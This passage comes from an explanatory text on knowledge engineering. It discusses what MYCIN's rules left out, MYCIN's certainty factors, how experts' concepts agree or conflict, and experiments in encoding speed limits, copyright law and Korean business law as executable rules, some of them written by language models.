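3. The teeth become permanently discoloured.
4. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
5. The physician should therefore not give the drug.

The rule keeps only the beginning and end of the chain. This usually does no harm, because the middle steps are the same for every young child. But suppose a six-year-old has a potentially fatal infection and tetracycline is the only drug available. A physician who knows the chain can see that the rule protects the child's teeth and can decide to break it. MYCIN would exclude the drug, because the rule doesn't record what harm tetracycline does or how serious that harm is.

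To make this decision by itself, the program would need both the chain and a way to compare the harm of discoloured teeth with the danger of the infection. MYCIN's certainty factors, numbers that express how strongly a rule supports its conclusion, could not provide this comparison. Clancey found that they generally mixed how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider it.

People also need the reason when they revise the rule. Clancey gives the age limit as eight in the chapter on tutoring but as seven in the 1986 and 1993 accounts. An engineer who found both versions in a knowledge base could not choose between them from the rules alone. Someone who knew about the teeth would at least know to ask when teeth stop developing.

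Rules can also fail in unusual circumstances. Freak winds once carried *Coccidioides* to the San Francisco Bay Area, where it caused meningitis in people who had not travelled to the San Joaquin Valley, the usual place of exposure. The disease mechanism had not changed, so a physician who understood it could make sense of the outbreak, but Clancey says MYCIN's rules could not have diagnosed these cases.

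The experts may not have been thinking about the steps they left out. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules they followed, they very often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. Even a reason that comes easily may be wrong. Medical students long learned to think of bacteria "eating" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Biologists have discredited the explanation, but the association still holds. An engineer who records a reason therefore has to check it separately from the rule.

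MYCIN's builders made many of these omissions deliberately. In *Additional Knowledge Structures*, a chapter of the same 1984 book, they write that they often discussed more detailed rules but left out those that would not improve the advice or make it clearer to clinicians. They point out that physicians prescribe furosemide for heart failure without thinking about how it works, unless the patient fails to respond. Leaving out such detail was sensible in a program for physicians, who could supply the mechanism themselves when a case was unusual. Early versions of MYCIN also had a "Justification" slot for the rule author's comments on why a rule was necessary.

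### A social assumption in the alcoholic rule

Another of MYCIN's rules has five conditions. In plain words:

```
IF   the infection is meningitis
AND  only circumstantial evidence is available
AND  the meningitis is bacterial
AND  the patient is over 17
AND  the patient is an alcoholic
THEN the organism may be Diplococcus pneumoniae (0.3)
     or E. coli (0.2)
```

The conditions all look alike, but the first three only establish the context. Alcoholism is the evidence, because it makes it easier for bacteria from the mouth and throat to reach the lungs and weakens the patient's resistance to infection. The age condition comes before the one about alcoholism to stop MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, and is not evidence about the organism.

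The order of the conditions makes no logical difference, but MYCIN checks them in turn, so with the last two reversed it might ask about a toddler's drinking. The order reflects the author's assumption that nobody aged 17 or under is an alcoholic, which the knowledge base never states in a form that a physician could reject. If a 16-year-old who drinks heavily gets meningitis, the rule does not fire and the drinking is not taken into account.

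Other rules check whether a patient has had surgery before checking for neurosurgery. These conditions have the same form as the pair about age and alcohol, but their connection is true by definition because neurosurgery is a kind of surgery. Clancey suggests giving the connection between age and alcoholism a certainty factor because it is only a social generalisation. An engineer could also write it as a separate rule, "If the patient is under 18, then the patient is probably not an alcoholic", which a physician could read and correct.

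Some of what MYCIN lacked was too obvious for anyone to mention. Clancey found that its knowledge base nowhere states that *E. coli* is a bacterium. MYCIN could do without this fact because its rules named *E. coli* directly as a possible cause. One rule, for example, goes straight from a low white blood cell count to three organisms. Clancey reconstructed the steps between them:

```
white cell count below 2.5
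  -> leukopenia (a shortage of white blood cells)
  -> a weakened immune system
  -> a patient with lowered defences
  -> infection by organisms that normally live in the body
  -> gram-negative rods, a group of bacteria
  -> E. coli, Pseudomonas or Klebsiella
```

Another rule links steroid drugs to the same three organisms, because steroids also weaken the immune system. A student who learns the middle steps can apply them to any other cause of weak immunity. MYCIN's engineers had to write a separate rule for each cause, and they could easily miss one because they had no general statement to check the rules against.

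### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey divides the missing knowledge into three kinds. *Strategy* is the plan that determines when to consider a rule. *Structure* is the set of categories that connects the plan to the facts of the subject. *Support* is the causal or factual justification for the rule.

| Kind of knowledge | Tetracycline rule | Steroids rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | when choosing a drug, check for reasons against it | look for factors that widen the range of possible causes |
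| Structure | age belongs with pregnancy and other facts about the patient that can rule out a drug | steroids lower a patient's defences; gram-negative rods are an unusual cause of meningitis |
| Support | the drug discolours growing teeth | steroids make the patient vulnerable to bacteria that normally live in the body |

MYCIN had no explicit strategy, so some of its behaviour was accidental. It tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. In one consultation it asked about alcoholism, which bears on *Diplococcus*, then asked three questions about other organisms before asking about the patient's spleen, which also bears on *Diplococcus*. There was no medical reason for this order, so a true explanation of it could not have taught a student anything about medicine.

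MYCIN had some rules about the order in which to use other rules. For a pelvic abscess, one such rule put rules about Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria, before rules about gram-positive rods. The underlying principle is to consider common causes first, but the rule does not state it, so an engineer would have to write a similar rule for every infection. The engineer could state the principle once only if the knowledge base's structure also recorded which causes are common.

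The length of a justification depends on the kind of rule. Clancey found four kinds in MYCIN:

- *Identification* rules classify something by its properties, such as an organism by its shape and its need for oxygen.
- *Causal* rules connect a condition with its causes or effects, as the steroids rule does.
- *World fact* rules rely on common knowledge, for example that a male patient is not pregnant.
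- *Domain fact* rules follow from definitions. If the gut absorbs a drug poorly, a patient who swallowed it has not received it adequately.

For all but the causal rules, naming the property, fact or definition is usually explanation enough.

Clancey and Reed Letsinger rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which stores its diagnostic strategy separately from its medical knowledge. This took many hours of consultation with the original authors about what the parts of each rule were for. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982), an earlier version of the same analysis, reports that other people found the rules difficult to modify. This is one team's experience, not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that engineers should record the purpose of each condition while its author is still available.

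### How far to explain, and what extra conditions cost

Clancey recommends making all three kinds of knowledge explicit, but he also saw that a causal explanation has no natural stopping place. Someone who learns that tetracycline binds to growing bones can ask how it binds, under what conditions and with which ions, and the explanation soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey would stop the explanation at something the learner already accepts, such as the fact that a child should not have black teeth.

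That is a good guide for a teacher but less useful for an engineer, because the amount of detail needed depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to break the rule needs to know about the teeth but not the chemistry. They may need the chemistry to decide whether to extend the rule to a new, related drug. An engineer can therefore choose where to stop only for the decisions they foresee.

Clancey steered physicians away from what he called the "bottomless pit" of support explanations. The NEOMYCIN research concentrated on strategy and structure, partly because they seemed limited enough to cover thoroughly. It therefore addressed the jumbled questions and the missing categories, but was not designed to supply the reason for the tetracycline rule.

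Another of Clancey's programs did produce reasons for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to one general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies there and causes symptoms. Every explanation therefore ended at the same point. The method works only where many rules share such an account. Clancey advises against making the program diagnose patients by following these steps, because physicians often cannot observe how an organism got in and have to infer it from the diagnosis.

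He later raised a different difficulty, that adding conditions can make a rule less robust. NEOMYCIN's strategy included the advice to "generalize questions", that is, to ask a broad question before a narrow one. An engineer might limit this to cases where, for example, the physician is in a hurry and the finding is rare. The program would then have to find out whether both conditions held, and it would stop following the advice in other situations where it might have helped.

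The tetracycline rule shows how this could cause harm. Suppose an engineer adds the circumstances in which a physician would break it:

```
IF   the patient is less than 8 years old
AND  the infection is not life-threatening
AND  another suitable drug is available
THEN don't prescribe tetracycline
```

The six-year-old with the fatal infection can now have the drug. But if nobody has recorded how serious an infection is, the program cannot establish the second condition, so the rule does not fire. A child with a mild infection might then receive tetracycline, which the original rule would have prevented. Keeping the original rule and adding an exception that applies only when a physician has confirmed the danger would be safer. The engineer could also attach the reason as a note, which the physician could read but the program could not reason with, and the rule would work as before.

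### Four ways for experts to agree or differ

When several experts contribute, the engineer also has to decide whose definitions to use. In *Comparing Conceptual Structures*, Shaw and Gaines distinguish four cases by whether two experts use the same terms and whether they make the same distinctions.

| Case | Terms | Distinctions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | same | same | two geographers apply "interval data" and "nominal data" to the same mapping techniques |
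| Conflict | same | different | they disagree about which techniques "require a model" |
| Correspondence | different | same | one says "low level data" where the other says "nominal data" |
| Contrast | different | different | one mathematician proves a theorem by algebra and another by geometry |

Conflict is the easiest to miss, because both experts will approve a sentence that means something different to each of them. Contrast causes less confusion, but the experts may find it very hard to understand each other.

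The geographers came from an earlier study by Shaw and Woodward of three specialists in mapping techniques for geological exploration. Shaw and Gaines used their repertory grids to develop a procedure for detecting the four cases:

1. The experts agree on a set of items, in this case mapping techniques.
2. Each expert separately chooses attributes and rates every item on them. A program looks for attributes that produce similar ratings, whatever their names. A match indicates correspondence, and an attribute with no match indicates contrast.
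3. The experts exchange attributes and rate the items again, without seeing each other's ratings. Similar ratings indicate consensus and different ones indicate conflict.

In one comparison, experts A and B rated 11 techniques from 1 to 5 on 12 of A's attributes. Four attributes scored above 80 per cent agreement, which Shaw and Gaines counted as consensus. Five scored below 70 per cent and counted as conflict, and the other three fell in between. On "requires a model", the differences between the two experts' ratings added up to 23 out of a possible 44:

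```
agreement = 1 − 23/44 ≈ 47.7%
```

These percentages make agreement look higher than it is. Two people choosing ratings at random would differ by an average of 1.6 points out of a possible 4, and so would score about 60 per cent. All five conflicts scored below that, and a score of 80 per cent is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

The experts disagreed about models most over probability mapping, a technique that expert A thought required a model and expert B thought did not. When the researchers asked why, they found that the two experts meant different things by "model". So the experts may have agreed about how the technique works, but an engineer who saw only their answers could not have known this.

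Correspondence is harder to establish from ratings. The program matched A's distinction between new and old techniques with B's distinction between "not widely used" and "widely used" techniques at 86.5 per cent. New techniques have usually had less time to spread, but the two distinctions differ in meaning. Shaw and Gaines acknowledge that similar ratings only approximate a shared concept, and that an expert can reject a match by offering a counterexample. An old technique that few people use would be a counterexample here.

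### Merging views or choosing one expert

An engineer might settle the dispute about probability mapping by averaging the experts' ratings. If A rates probability mapping 5 for requiring a model and B rates it 1, the average is 3, which suggests that it partly requires one, though neither expert thinks so. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, credit a 1963 paper by Tucker and Messick with the same warning, that a group average may not resemble any actual participant.

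Merging terms can also lose distinctions. Four of A's attributes had B's "local – global" as their closest match. One of the four was also called "local – global", but another was "discontinuous – continuous". An engineer who kept only B's term would lose little when describing the techniques in the study. The loss would become apparent if someone later added a technique that was local but continuous.

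Relying on one expert avoids such mixtures but leaves out what only the others know. The table compares all three geographers to give a rough idea of how much is lost. It shows the share of the other experts' attributes that had a match above 80 per cent among the chosen expert's.

| Chosen expert | A's attributes matched | B's attributes matched | C's attributes matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 61.1% | 42.9% |
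| B | 62.5% | – | 71.4% |
| C | 31.3% | 44.4% | – |

Expert B looks like the best choice, and Shaw and Gaines suggest that B had a deeper knowledge of the topic. But B supplied 18 attributes to A's 16, which gave the program more chances to find a match. Even so, more than a third of A's distinctions had no close counterpart in B's list. Expert C had a different point of view, so an engineer who chose C would lose the most from the other experts. An engineer who chose A would lose more than half of C's distinctions.

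Gaines, in *Social and Cognitive Processes in Knowledge Acquisition*, argues that complete agreement among experts is unlikely and undesirable, because a field develops partly through competing interpretations. He recommends keeping conflicting views in the system and using them to produce "dissenting" opinions, so that users can see the limits of expertise. The Aquinas system let users ask for such opinions. Shaw and Gaines similarly suggest labelling each rule with its source.

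This preserves the disagreement but leaves the user, who often knows less than either expert, to resolve it. It is also unsuitable when the experts only use a word differently. Suppose expert A contributed the rule "if a technique requires a model, ask a geologist to build one first", and expert B entered probability mapping as requiring no model. The combined system will not ask for a geologist, although A would have. The engineer should first ask both experts what they mean by "model", and keep both opinions only if they still disagree.

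Recorded reasons make that conversation easier. If one physician sets the age limit for tetracycline at seven and another at eight, the limits alone do not explain the difference. The physicians might disagree about when teeth stop developing, which they could check, or about how much risk to accept. An engineer who averages the two limits would not resolve either disagreement.

### Forsythe's fieldwork

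The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did extended fieldwork among knowledge engineers building expert systems, and thought that the engineers' own habits explained some of what their systems lacked. *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993) reports that they used the word "work" selectively and systematically left some of their own activities out when describing what they did. Forsythe argues that they were equally selective in studying experts.

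The knowledge engineers Forsythe studied interviewed experts but tended not to watch them at work, and they let one expert represent a whole field. They also paid little attention to the social side of expertise. Forsythe argued that an engineer who does not count consulting a colleague as work is unlikely to ask a physician about it. This leaves the knowledge base incomplete, and the program may "fall off the knowledge cliff" when it meets a real situation. The engineers regarded such failures as purely technical, whereas Forsythe also blamed their unexamined assumptions about what counts as work.

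In his student essay *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, Daniel Roy replies that Forsythe focused too narrowly on knowledge engineers. Any notation for knowledge commits its users to describing certain kinds of things and reasoning in certain ways, so some of the selectivity may come from the notation. MYCIN gives this view some support, because its rule language could not express that a white cell count is one component of a complete blood count, however carefully an engineer had observed the laboratory.

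The two explanations are compatible but suggest different remedies. If the problem is habit, engineers should spend more time watching experts; if it is notation, they need a better notation. Fieldwork can show what engineers overlook, but measuring how much this contributes to a system's failure would require comparing systems built with and without observation of experts.

### Was there a single meaning to recover?

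By 1993, Clancey had come to doubt that MYCIN's rules had ever had one correct meaning. As a newcomer, he had labelled his printout of them "What Mycin Knows". He now thought "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate, and wrote that there was no such thing as "the meaning" of a representation. He mocked the idea of engineers as priests who receive the word from experts, add nothing and hand it down as commandments. In *Practice Cannot be Reduced to Theory* (1993), he argues that plans and procedures, and their meanings, develop during the work itself.

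MYCIN's developers, for example, used the term "significance" for more and more purposes, until it covered both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination. In the 1980s, Clancey called this "concept broadening" and hoped that better-designed representations would prevent it. By 1993, he regarded it as an inherent part of how representations change.

He also changed his mind about support knowledge, which he had thought of as an objective record of why a rule was correct. He now preferred a "design rationale" that explains what went wrong when people used the previous version. For the tetracycline rule, this might be a note that the program had recommended the drug for a four-year-old. The writer of such a note knows where to stop, because it needs to describe only the failure that led to the change. But a physician could not learn from it when to break the rule unless it also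 mentioned the drug's effect on children's teeth.

Explication can lose something even if there was no single meaning to recover, because a model can still be better or worse for a purpose. Shaw and Gaines, who also reject the idea of one correct set of concepts, describe knowledge acquisition as a negotiation that produces approximations "adequate for some practical purpose". MYCIN's rules were adequate for advising physicians but not for teaching students. The program will ignore a 16-year-old's heavy drinking, whatever the true meaning of "alcoholic" is. Clancey himself still thought that his division into strategy, structure and support held up.

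It is harder to say which methods produce better models. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* considers methods that might answer the challenge from situated cognition, the view that what people know depends on the situation in which they use it. These include repertory grids, machine learning and tools that let experts criticise a system's conclusions. The paper concludes that nobody could yet rank them, because the field had run only a few, poorly controlled experiments.

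Clancey later suggested one practical test. He wrote that, in hindsight, he would have given MYCIN to medical students before building GUIDON and challenged them to defeat it with new cases from the clinic, then explain why it failed.

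## Formalisation as rules

Clancey wished he had challenged students to defeat MYCIN with a new case. MYCIN's failure on such a case might have come from a mistake in the medicine, a mistake in the explication, or a rule language that could not express what the physicians knew. This last kind of loss is fairly easy to see with production rules because they are a very simple formal language.

### From a regularity to a rule

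A reasoner can test a condition only if the engineer has written it in the same form as the facts. MYCIN stored most facts as triples of an object, an attribute and a value. The livestock adviser's remarks might become:

| Adviser's words | Object | Attribute | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "all huddled up" | pen 3 | huddling | yes |
| "shivering" | pen 3 | shivering | yes |
| "just the one pen" | barn | number of pens affected | 1 |

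The choice of object limits which rules an engineer can write. An engineer who attaches "huddling" to the barn instead of the pen cannot write a rule about one draughty pen.

The barn program described earlier worked forward from the farmer's facts. To work backward, the reasoner starts with the goal of finding a recommendation and looks up the rules that conclude one. Rule 2 depends on whether the animals are too cold, so the reasoner checks Rule 1 and asks the farmer whether they are huddling. If the answer is no, Rule 1 fails and the reasoner skips the question about insulation.

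*Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the book by MYCIN's builders, reports that this method was adequate for expert-level reasoning and easy to explain to the physicians who wrote rules. Its main disadvantage was that users could not volunteer information. The builders also ran a few rules forward, such as the one about male patients and pregnancy, to spare physicians pointless questions.

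Much can depend on one answer, as in a MYCIN consultation printed by Clancey. The physician typed NO when asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with lowered defences against infection.

```
not a compromised host  ->  definitely not immunosuppressed
not immunosuppressed    ->  definitely has not received steroids
no steroids             ->  the steroids rule cannot fire
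```

MYCIN therefore concluded, without asking, that the patient had not taken steroids. A physician who reserved "compromised" for leukaemia or transplant patients could have given the same answer about somebody on steroids, and MYCIN would then have drawn a false conclusion with certainty. Each rule is reasonable if everyone uses "compromised" as the rule's author did.

### Sharp lines for vague words

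A rule's condition either holds or does not, so a vague word such as "low" needs an exact boundary. MYCIN's rule about low white cell counts applies below 2.5, so it covers a patient with a count of 2.4 but not one with 2.6, although no physician would treat the two differently because of that gap. An engineer can write several rules for different ranges, but the conclusion still changes abruptly at each boundary, though by a smaller amount.

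Vague wording in clinical guidelines is hard to formalise as rules. If a guideline advises doctors to "consider" a lower dose for "frail" patients, a programmer has to decide which patients count as frail and what the program should do for them. It could display a reminder, ask for a reason if the doctor keeps the usual dose, or change the dose itself. The panel that wrote the guideline may have chosen vague words precisely to leave the judgement to the doctor.

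### Exceptions and defaults

A rule also has a fixed list of conditions, but there is no obvious end to the circumstances that could make it wrong. Insulating a cold barn is good advice unless the farmer is about to demolish it, the animals are leaving next week, or the insulation would block the only ventilation. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called this the qualification problem. In his example, people can cross a river in a rowing boat if it has oars, does not leak, and meets an indefinite number of other conditions.

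Default reasoning avoids having to check every condition first. The reasoner draws the usual conclusion unless it has grounds for an exception. Suppose the adviser adds that feverish animals also huddle and shiver. In defeasible logic, a formal version of this idea, the engineer could write:

```
r:  huddling and shivering  =>  too cold
s:  fever                   =>  not too cold
s > r
```

The last line gives rule *s* priority. Without it, a reasoner given both the shivering and the fever would find two applicable rules with opposite conclusions and draw neither. If nobody has mentioned a fever, *s* does not apply and the reasoner concludes that the animals are too cold. Adding "and no fever" to the first rule instead would block that rule whenever nobody had recorded whether there was a fever. The expanded tetracycline rule has the same weakness.

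Defaults therefore let a program answer when information is missing, but the answer will sometimes be wrong. Someone still has to think of the exceptions. If the adviser never mentions fever, the program will recommend insulation for sick animals.

### Certainty factors

Experts often say that one thing suggests another, which a plain rule turns into "if this, then that". MYCIN's builders dealt with this by attaching a certainty factor to each rule. *Major Lessons from This Work* explains that they asked physicians how much more strongly they believed a conclusion once they knew that the conditions held. For supporting evidence, the factor was roughly:

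```
      P(h given e) − P(h)
CF =  -------------------
           1 − P(h)
```

Here *h* is the hypothesis, *e* is the evidence and *P* is probability. The factor is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. Suppose a physician thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that *E. coli* is the cause, and learning about steroids raises this to 46 per cent. The evidence has removed 36 of the 90 percentage points of doubt, so the factor is 0.4.

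That is the factor for *E. coli* in MYCIN's steroids rule. The low white-cell rule has a factor of 0.75. When two rules support the same conclusion, with factors *a* and *b*, MYCIN combines them like this:

```
combined factor = a + b(1 − a)
                = 0.4 + 0.75 × (1 − 0.4)
                = 0.85
```

The steroid rule leaves 60 per cent of the doubt, and the rule for a low white cell count removes three-quarters of that, leaving 15 per cent. The order of the rules does not affect the result. But with a white cell count of 2.6, the second rule would not fire and the factor would stay at 0.4.

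Both rules rest on the same reason, a weakened immune system. A physician who already knows that the patient's defences are low learns less from a second sign of it. The factor should be 0.75 if the second sign adds nothing, but a higher figure may be right if the two signs together indicate a much weaker immune system than either alone. The formula gives 0.85 in both cases, because the rules don't record why they support the conclusion.

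Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, showed that certainty factors agree with probability theory only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, and the network of rules forms a tree. Heckerman adds that these assumptions rarely hold in practice. For example, among patients without *E. coli*, those on steroids would have to be exactly as likely as the others to have a low white cell count.

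Heckerman also found that the original definition of the factors is inconsistent with the way MYCIN combines them. The example of a 10 per cent starting probability shows how large the inconsistency is.

| How the two findings are related | Probability of *E. coli* | Factor under the original definition |
|---|---|---|
| Steroids add nothing to the low count | 77.5% | 0.75 |
| MYCIN's formula | 86.5% | 0.85 |
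| Independent, as Heckerman requires | 96.4% | 0.96 |

Under the original definition, MYCIN's answer is too high if the second sign is redundant and too low if it is independent. The correct value for an independent sign also depends on the starting probability, which the combining formula leaves out.

To remedy this, Heckerman redefined the factor in terms of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the evidence is when the hypothesis is true as when it is false. In one version, a factor of 0.4 means the evidence is 1.67 times as common among patients with *E. coli* as among others, and 0.75 means it is four times as common. Multiplying the ratios gives 6.67, which corresponds to a factor of 0.85. With this definition, the formula is exact for independent evidence, but when two pieces of evidence share a cause, it still counts that cause twice.

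MYCIN's builders knew that overlapping rules could count the same evidence more than once, and they deliberately accepted some of this. Patients' records are often incomplete, so the builders wanted several routes to a conclusion in case one piece of evidence was missing. The program had no safeguard against repeated counting when all the evidence was present, so rule writers had to put related evidence into a single rule where they could, or lower the certainty factors to compensate.

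An engineer could also add the missing middle step. The steroids and the low count would each support "weakened immune system", and a single rule would lead from there to *E. coli*. If that rule had a factor of 0.75, signs of weak immunity could not raise the certainty of *E. coli* above 0.75, however many there were. Belief networks represent such dependencies explicitly using probabilities, and Heckerman and Shortliffe conclude in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that they overcome many of the scheme's limitations. But they can require many more numbers. A full table for one conclusion with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, whereas three rules need three factors. MYCIN's builders say that their experts could not supply all the numbers a full probabilistic treatment would have required.

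When the team tested how sensitive MYCIN was to its factors, they found that the exact values mattered little. Experts needed only four or five degrees of strength, although the scale was continuous, so rule authors did not need to worry about the difference between 0.7 and 0.8. This tolerance for rounding does not extend to errors that all go in one direction, such as double counting. Enough weak evidence will make any conclusion look nearly certain. For example, 21 rules with factors of 0.2 would raise a conclusion above 0.99.

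Small differences can also matter near a cut-off. MYCIN disregarded anything with a factor of 0.2 or less, mainly to avoid asking unnecessary questions. Two rules with factors of 0.11 would put an organism on the list by themselves, because they combine to give 0.208, but two rules with factors of 0.1 would not, because they give only 0.19. Some rule writers set their factors with the cut-off in mind, so the factors reflected both how strong they thought the evidence was and what they wanted the program to do.

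### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Law seems easier to formalise as rules than medicine, because people have already written it as conditions and consequences. Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, note that researchers now question the long-held view that coding law is close to literal translation. Governments have a practical interest in this question, and the OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) lists initiatives in seven countries, from France to New Zealand, and warns of duplication and inconsistent implementation.

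Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues tested the idea on a law that seems to need no interpretation. In their experiment, presented in 2013, 52 programmers separately wrote programs to enforce a speed limit. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks. All received the same speed readings from a commuter's Toyota Prius and the same list of limits. One group had to implement the letter of the law. Others were given a specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

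According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability*, the number of tickets for this drive of about an hour ranged from zero to the number of readings above the limit. Suppose a car records its speed every second and the driver stays three miles an hour over the limit for five minutes. A program issues 300 tickets if it treats each reading as an offence, one if it treats the whole stretch as an offence, and none if it allows a margin of five miles an hour.

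A speed limit does not specify how many offences five minutes of speeding amounts to. The question hardly arises when a police officer takes occasional readings with a speed gun, but whoever automates enforcement has to answer it. By contrast, a limit of 60 plainly excludes 63, so a program that tolerates 63 departs from the text, though it may come closer to what the police do. It may also be fairer, since hills can push a car over the limit even when its cruise control is set correctly. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that programmers who wrote such programs did not want to drive under them, except for one who would if she could write in an exemption for herself.

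The reported range covers all the programs together, so it does not show how much the specification helped. The students also had no legal training, and lawyers might have agreed more closely.

### Three lawyers and a copyright act

In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) gave a similar task to three legally trained research assistants who had already worked together on coding law. The assistants used Turnip, a language based on defeasible logic that can also mark an action as obligatory, permitted or prohibited. In the first week, each separately encoded four sections of Australia's Copyright Act, on exceptions such as research and parody. In the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on names for the key conditions before separately encoding three other sections. They had up to seven and a half hours for the coding each week.

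Witt and colleagues measured the similarity of two people's work by dividing the number of items the two had in common by the average number they had written. They did this once with the files as submitted and again after "cleaning", which meant standardising features such as spelling and tense and repairing rules that would not run.

| Average similarity between pairs | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
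| Conditions, as submitted | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Conditions, after cleaning | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.0% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.9% | 38.7% |

Agreeing on vocabulary seems to have helped a great deal with the conditions but much less with the rules built from them. The comparison between weeks is rough because there were only three participants and the sections changed. The measure also counts differences of style as disagreement. For example, "If A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two, with identical results. In week 2, one participant wrote 24 rules and the others wrote 43 each, so even if all 24 had matched, their similarity to either of the other sets could not have exceeded 72 per cent.

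Other differences do affect the meaning. The Act lists five matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard when judging whether copying for research is fair. One participant coded them as plain facts instead of obligations, so the program could not represent the duty to consider them. In the rules that Witt and colleagues print, only one of the three participants includes the amount of the work copied, although the others may have dealt with it elsewhere. One participant also treated "research or study" as a single condition, although a court had considered the two separately.

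The participants also disagreed, less visibly, about how to encode a right that applies to literary works "other than a computer program". One wrote "not a computer program" as a condition of the rule. Another wrote a general rule with an overriding exception for computer programs. Witt and colleagues call both technically sound, and the two give the same result whenever someone has recorded what kind of work it is. If nobody has, then by the definitions of defeasible logic the first version yields no conclusion, while under the second the right applies, and the Act does not specify which result is correct.

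An engineer can sort such differences by running both versions on the same cases, including some with missing facts. If the results always match, the difference is probably one of style. If they don't, the engineer has to check whether the text rules out one version.

| Difference | Effect | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| One rule with "or", or two separate rules | none | style |
| A duty coded as a plain fact | the duty disappears | error of translation |
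| One ticket per reading, or one per stretch of speeding | 300 tickets or one | choice left open by the text |
| A condition, or an exception | differs when a fact is missing | choice left open by the text |

An engineer can correct a translation error by rereading the source, but if the text leaves a choice open, someone with the authority to make that choice has to do so. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) found a regulation on tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours, so unclear that programmers were in effect deciding what was legal. Participants in the copyright study marked vague terms with an asterisk to show that a person had to interpret them. This keeps the choice open, but the program cannot then decide the case alone.

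Translation errors are harder to find than they appear in the table, even for lawyers. *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language for statutes, describes a study in which French lawyers read code for part of the US tax law after a two-hour course. The researchers had planted a bug in the code. Seven lawyers said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but five of them had missed the bug. The lawyers did not know US tax law, and the researchers considered the result very encouraging after so little training.

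### Language models as coders

An experienced coder can encode only four or five pages of law a day by hand, according to anecdotal estimates cited in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked language models to encode part of an Australian code on how telephone companies handle complaints, and compared the results with 52 rules written by experts. The table shows three of their tests. Before the last one, they trained GPT-4o further on 44 other passages from the same code.

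| Model | Rules written | Conclusion matches an expert rule | Conditions match too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47 | 42 | 32 |
| o3 | 57 | 44 | 36 |
| GPT-4o with extra training | 45 | 41 | 36 |

The models were better at identifying what a company must do than when it must do it. Of the 42 GPT-4o rules with a matching conclusion, ten had different conditions. Typical faults were too many or too few conditions, or an "and" where the text required an "or". These models are now well behind the best available, so the numbers are a poor guide to current performance.

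Some of the mismatches came from the experts' encoding rather than the models'. One clause requires a company to explain its internal procedures if a customer is unhappy with the timeframes or wants a complaint treated as urgent. The experts had encoded only the first situation, so when some models encoded both, the scoring counted the extra rules as errors. Horner and colleagues point out that there may be no single correct encoding to score against, because every encoding is an interpretation and only a court can give an authoritative one.

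Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, tried to get round this by comparing rules with what happened in practice. South Korean law gives benefits to small and medium-sized enterprises, and listed companies state in their annual reports whether they qualify. Bae encoded the law by hand and checked the result against 10,901 such statements, each covering one company in one year. The rule agreed with 89.1 per cent of them, but with only 76.8 per cent where the company's revenue was within 20 per cent of the legal ceiling. In a sample of 60 disagreements, about 32 per cent pointed to ownership conditions the rule had left out, and about 27 per cent to grace periods that had started before the data began.

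The records also provide evidence on how to read an ambiguous provision in the law. When the ceilings changed in 2015, companies that had qualified under the old rules kept their status until 31 March 2018. The same provision denies these companies the usual three-year grace period for firms that outgrow the ceilings. This could mean that they cannot have the grace period while their old status lasts, or that they can never have it. Bae found no official ruling on the point and encoded the second reading. The two readings give different results for 189 of the annual statements, and 130 of those fit Bae's reading.

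That is evidence of how companies understood the provision, and a court could still disagree with most of them. The balance also depended on an audit that corrected some of the labels, because it had been close before then. Still, Bae could use the records as a check, which rereading the provision would not have provided.

Bae then had four language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, write rules from different selections of the law. In the preplanned comparison, no selection was better across all four models. In later, exploratory analyses, giving the models the right provisions helped more when their rules were scored against Bae's own encoding than against the records. Part of that difference comes from how the comparison works, but it also shows how a model can score higher because its rules match the evaluator's interpretation of the law.

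A rule can also match the records without being a correct translation. In an early run, one model wrote a rule without the 2015 transitional provision in its input. The rule applied the ordinary grace period to the companies covered by that provision, which gave them the right status until 2018 but for the wrong legal reason. On Bae's reading, the grace period and the transitional provision give different results after that, so only cases from later years could have exposed the mistake.

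## Formalisation as ontologies

An ontology describes the kinds of things in a subject and how they relate. For example, it would include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium, which MYCIN's knowledge base did not include. Another program decides what to do for a patient or a cold barn.

### Classes, properties and derived links

Engineers often write ontologies in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard based on description logics. These are formal languages restricted enough that a reasoner can work out every subclass link that follows from the definitions.

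An OWL ontology has *classes*, which are kinds of things, and *properties*, which relate one thing to another. A *subclass link* means that every member of one class also belongs to another. A *restriction* uses a property to describe a class, such as the class of everything located in some part of the heart.

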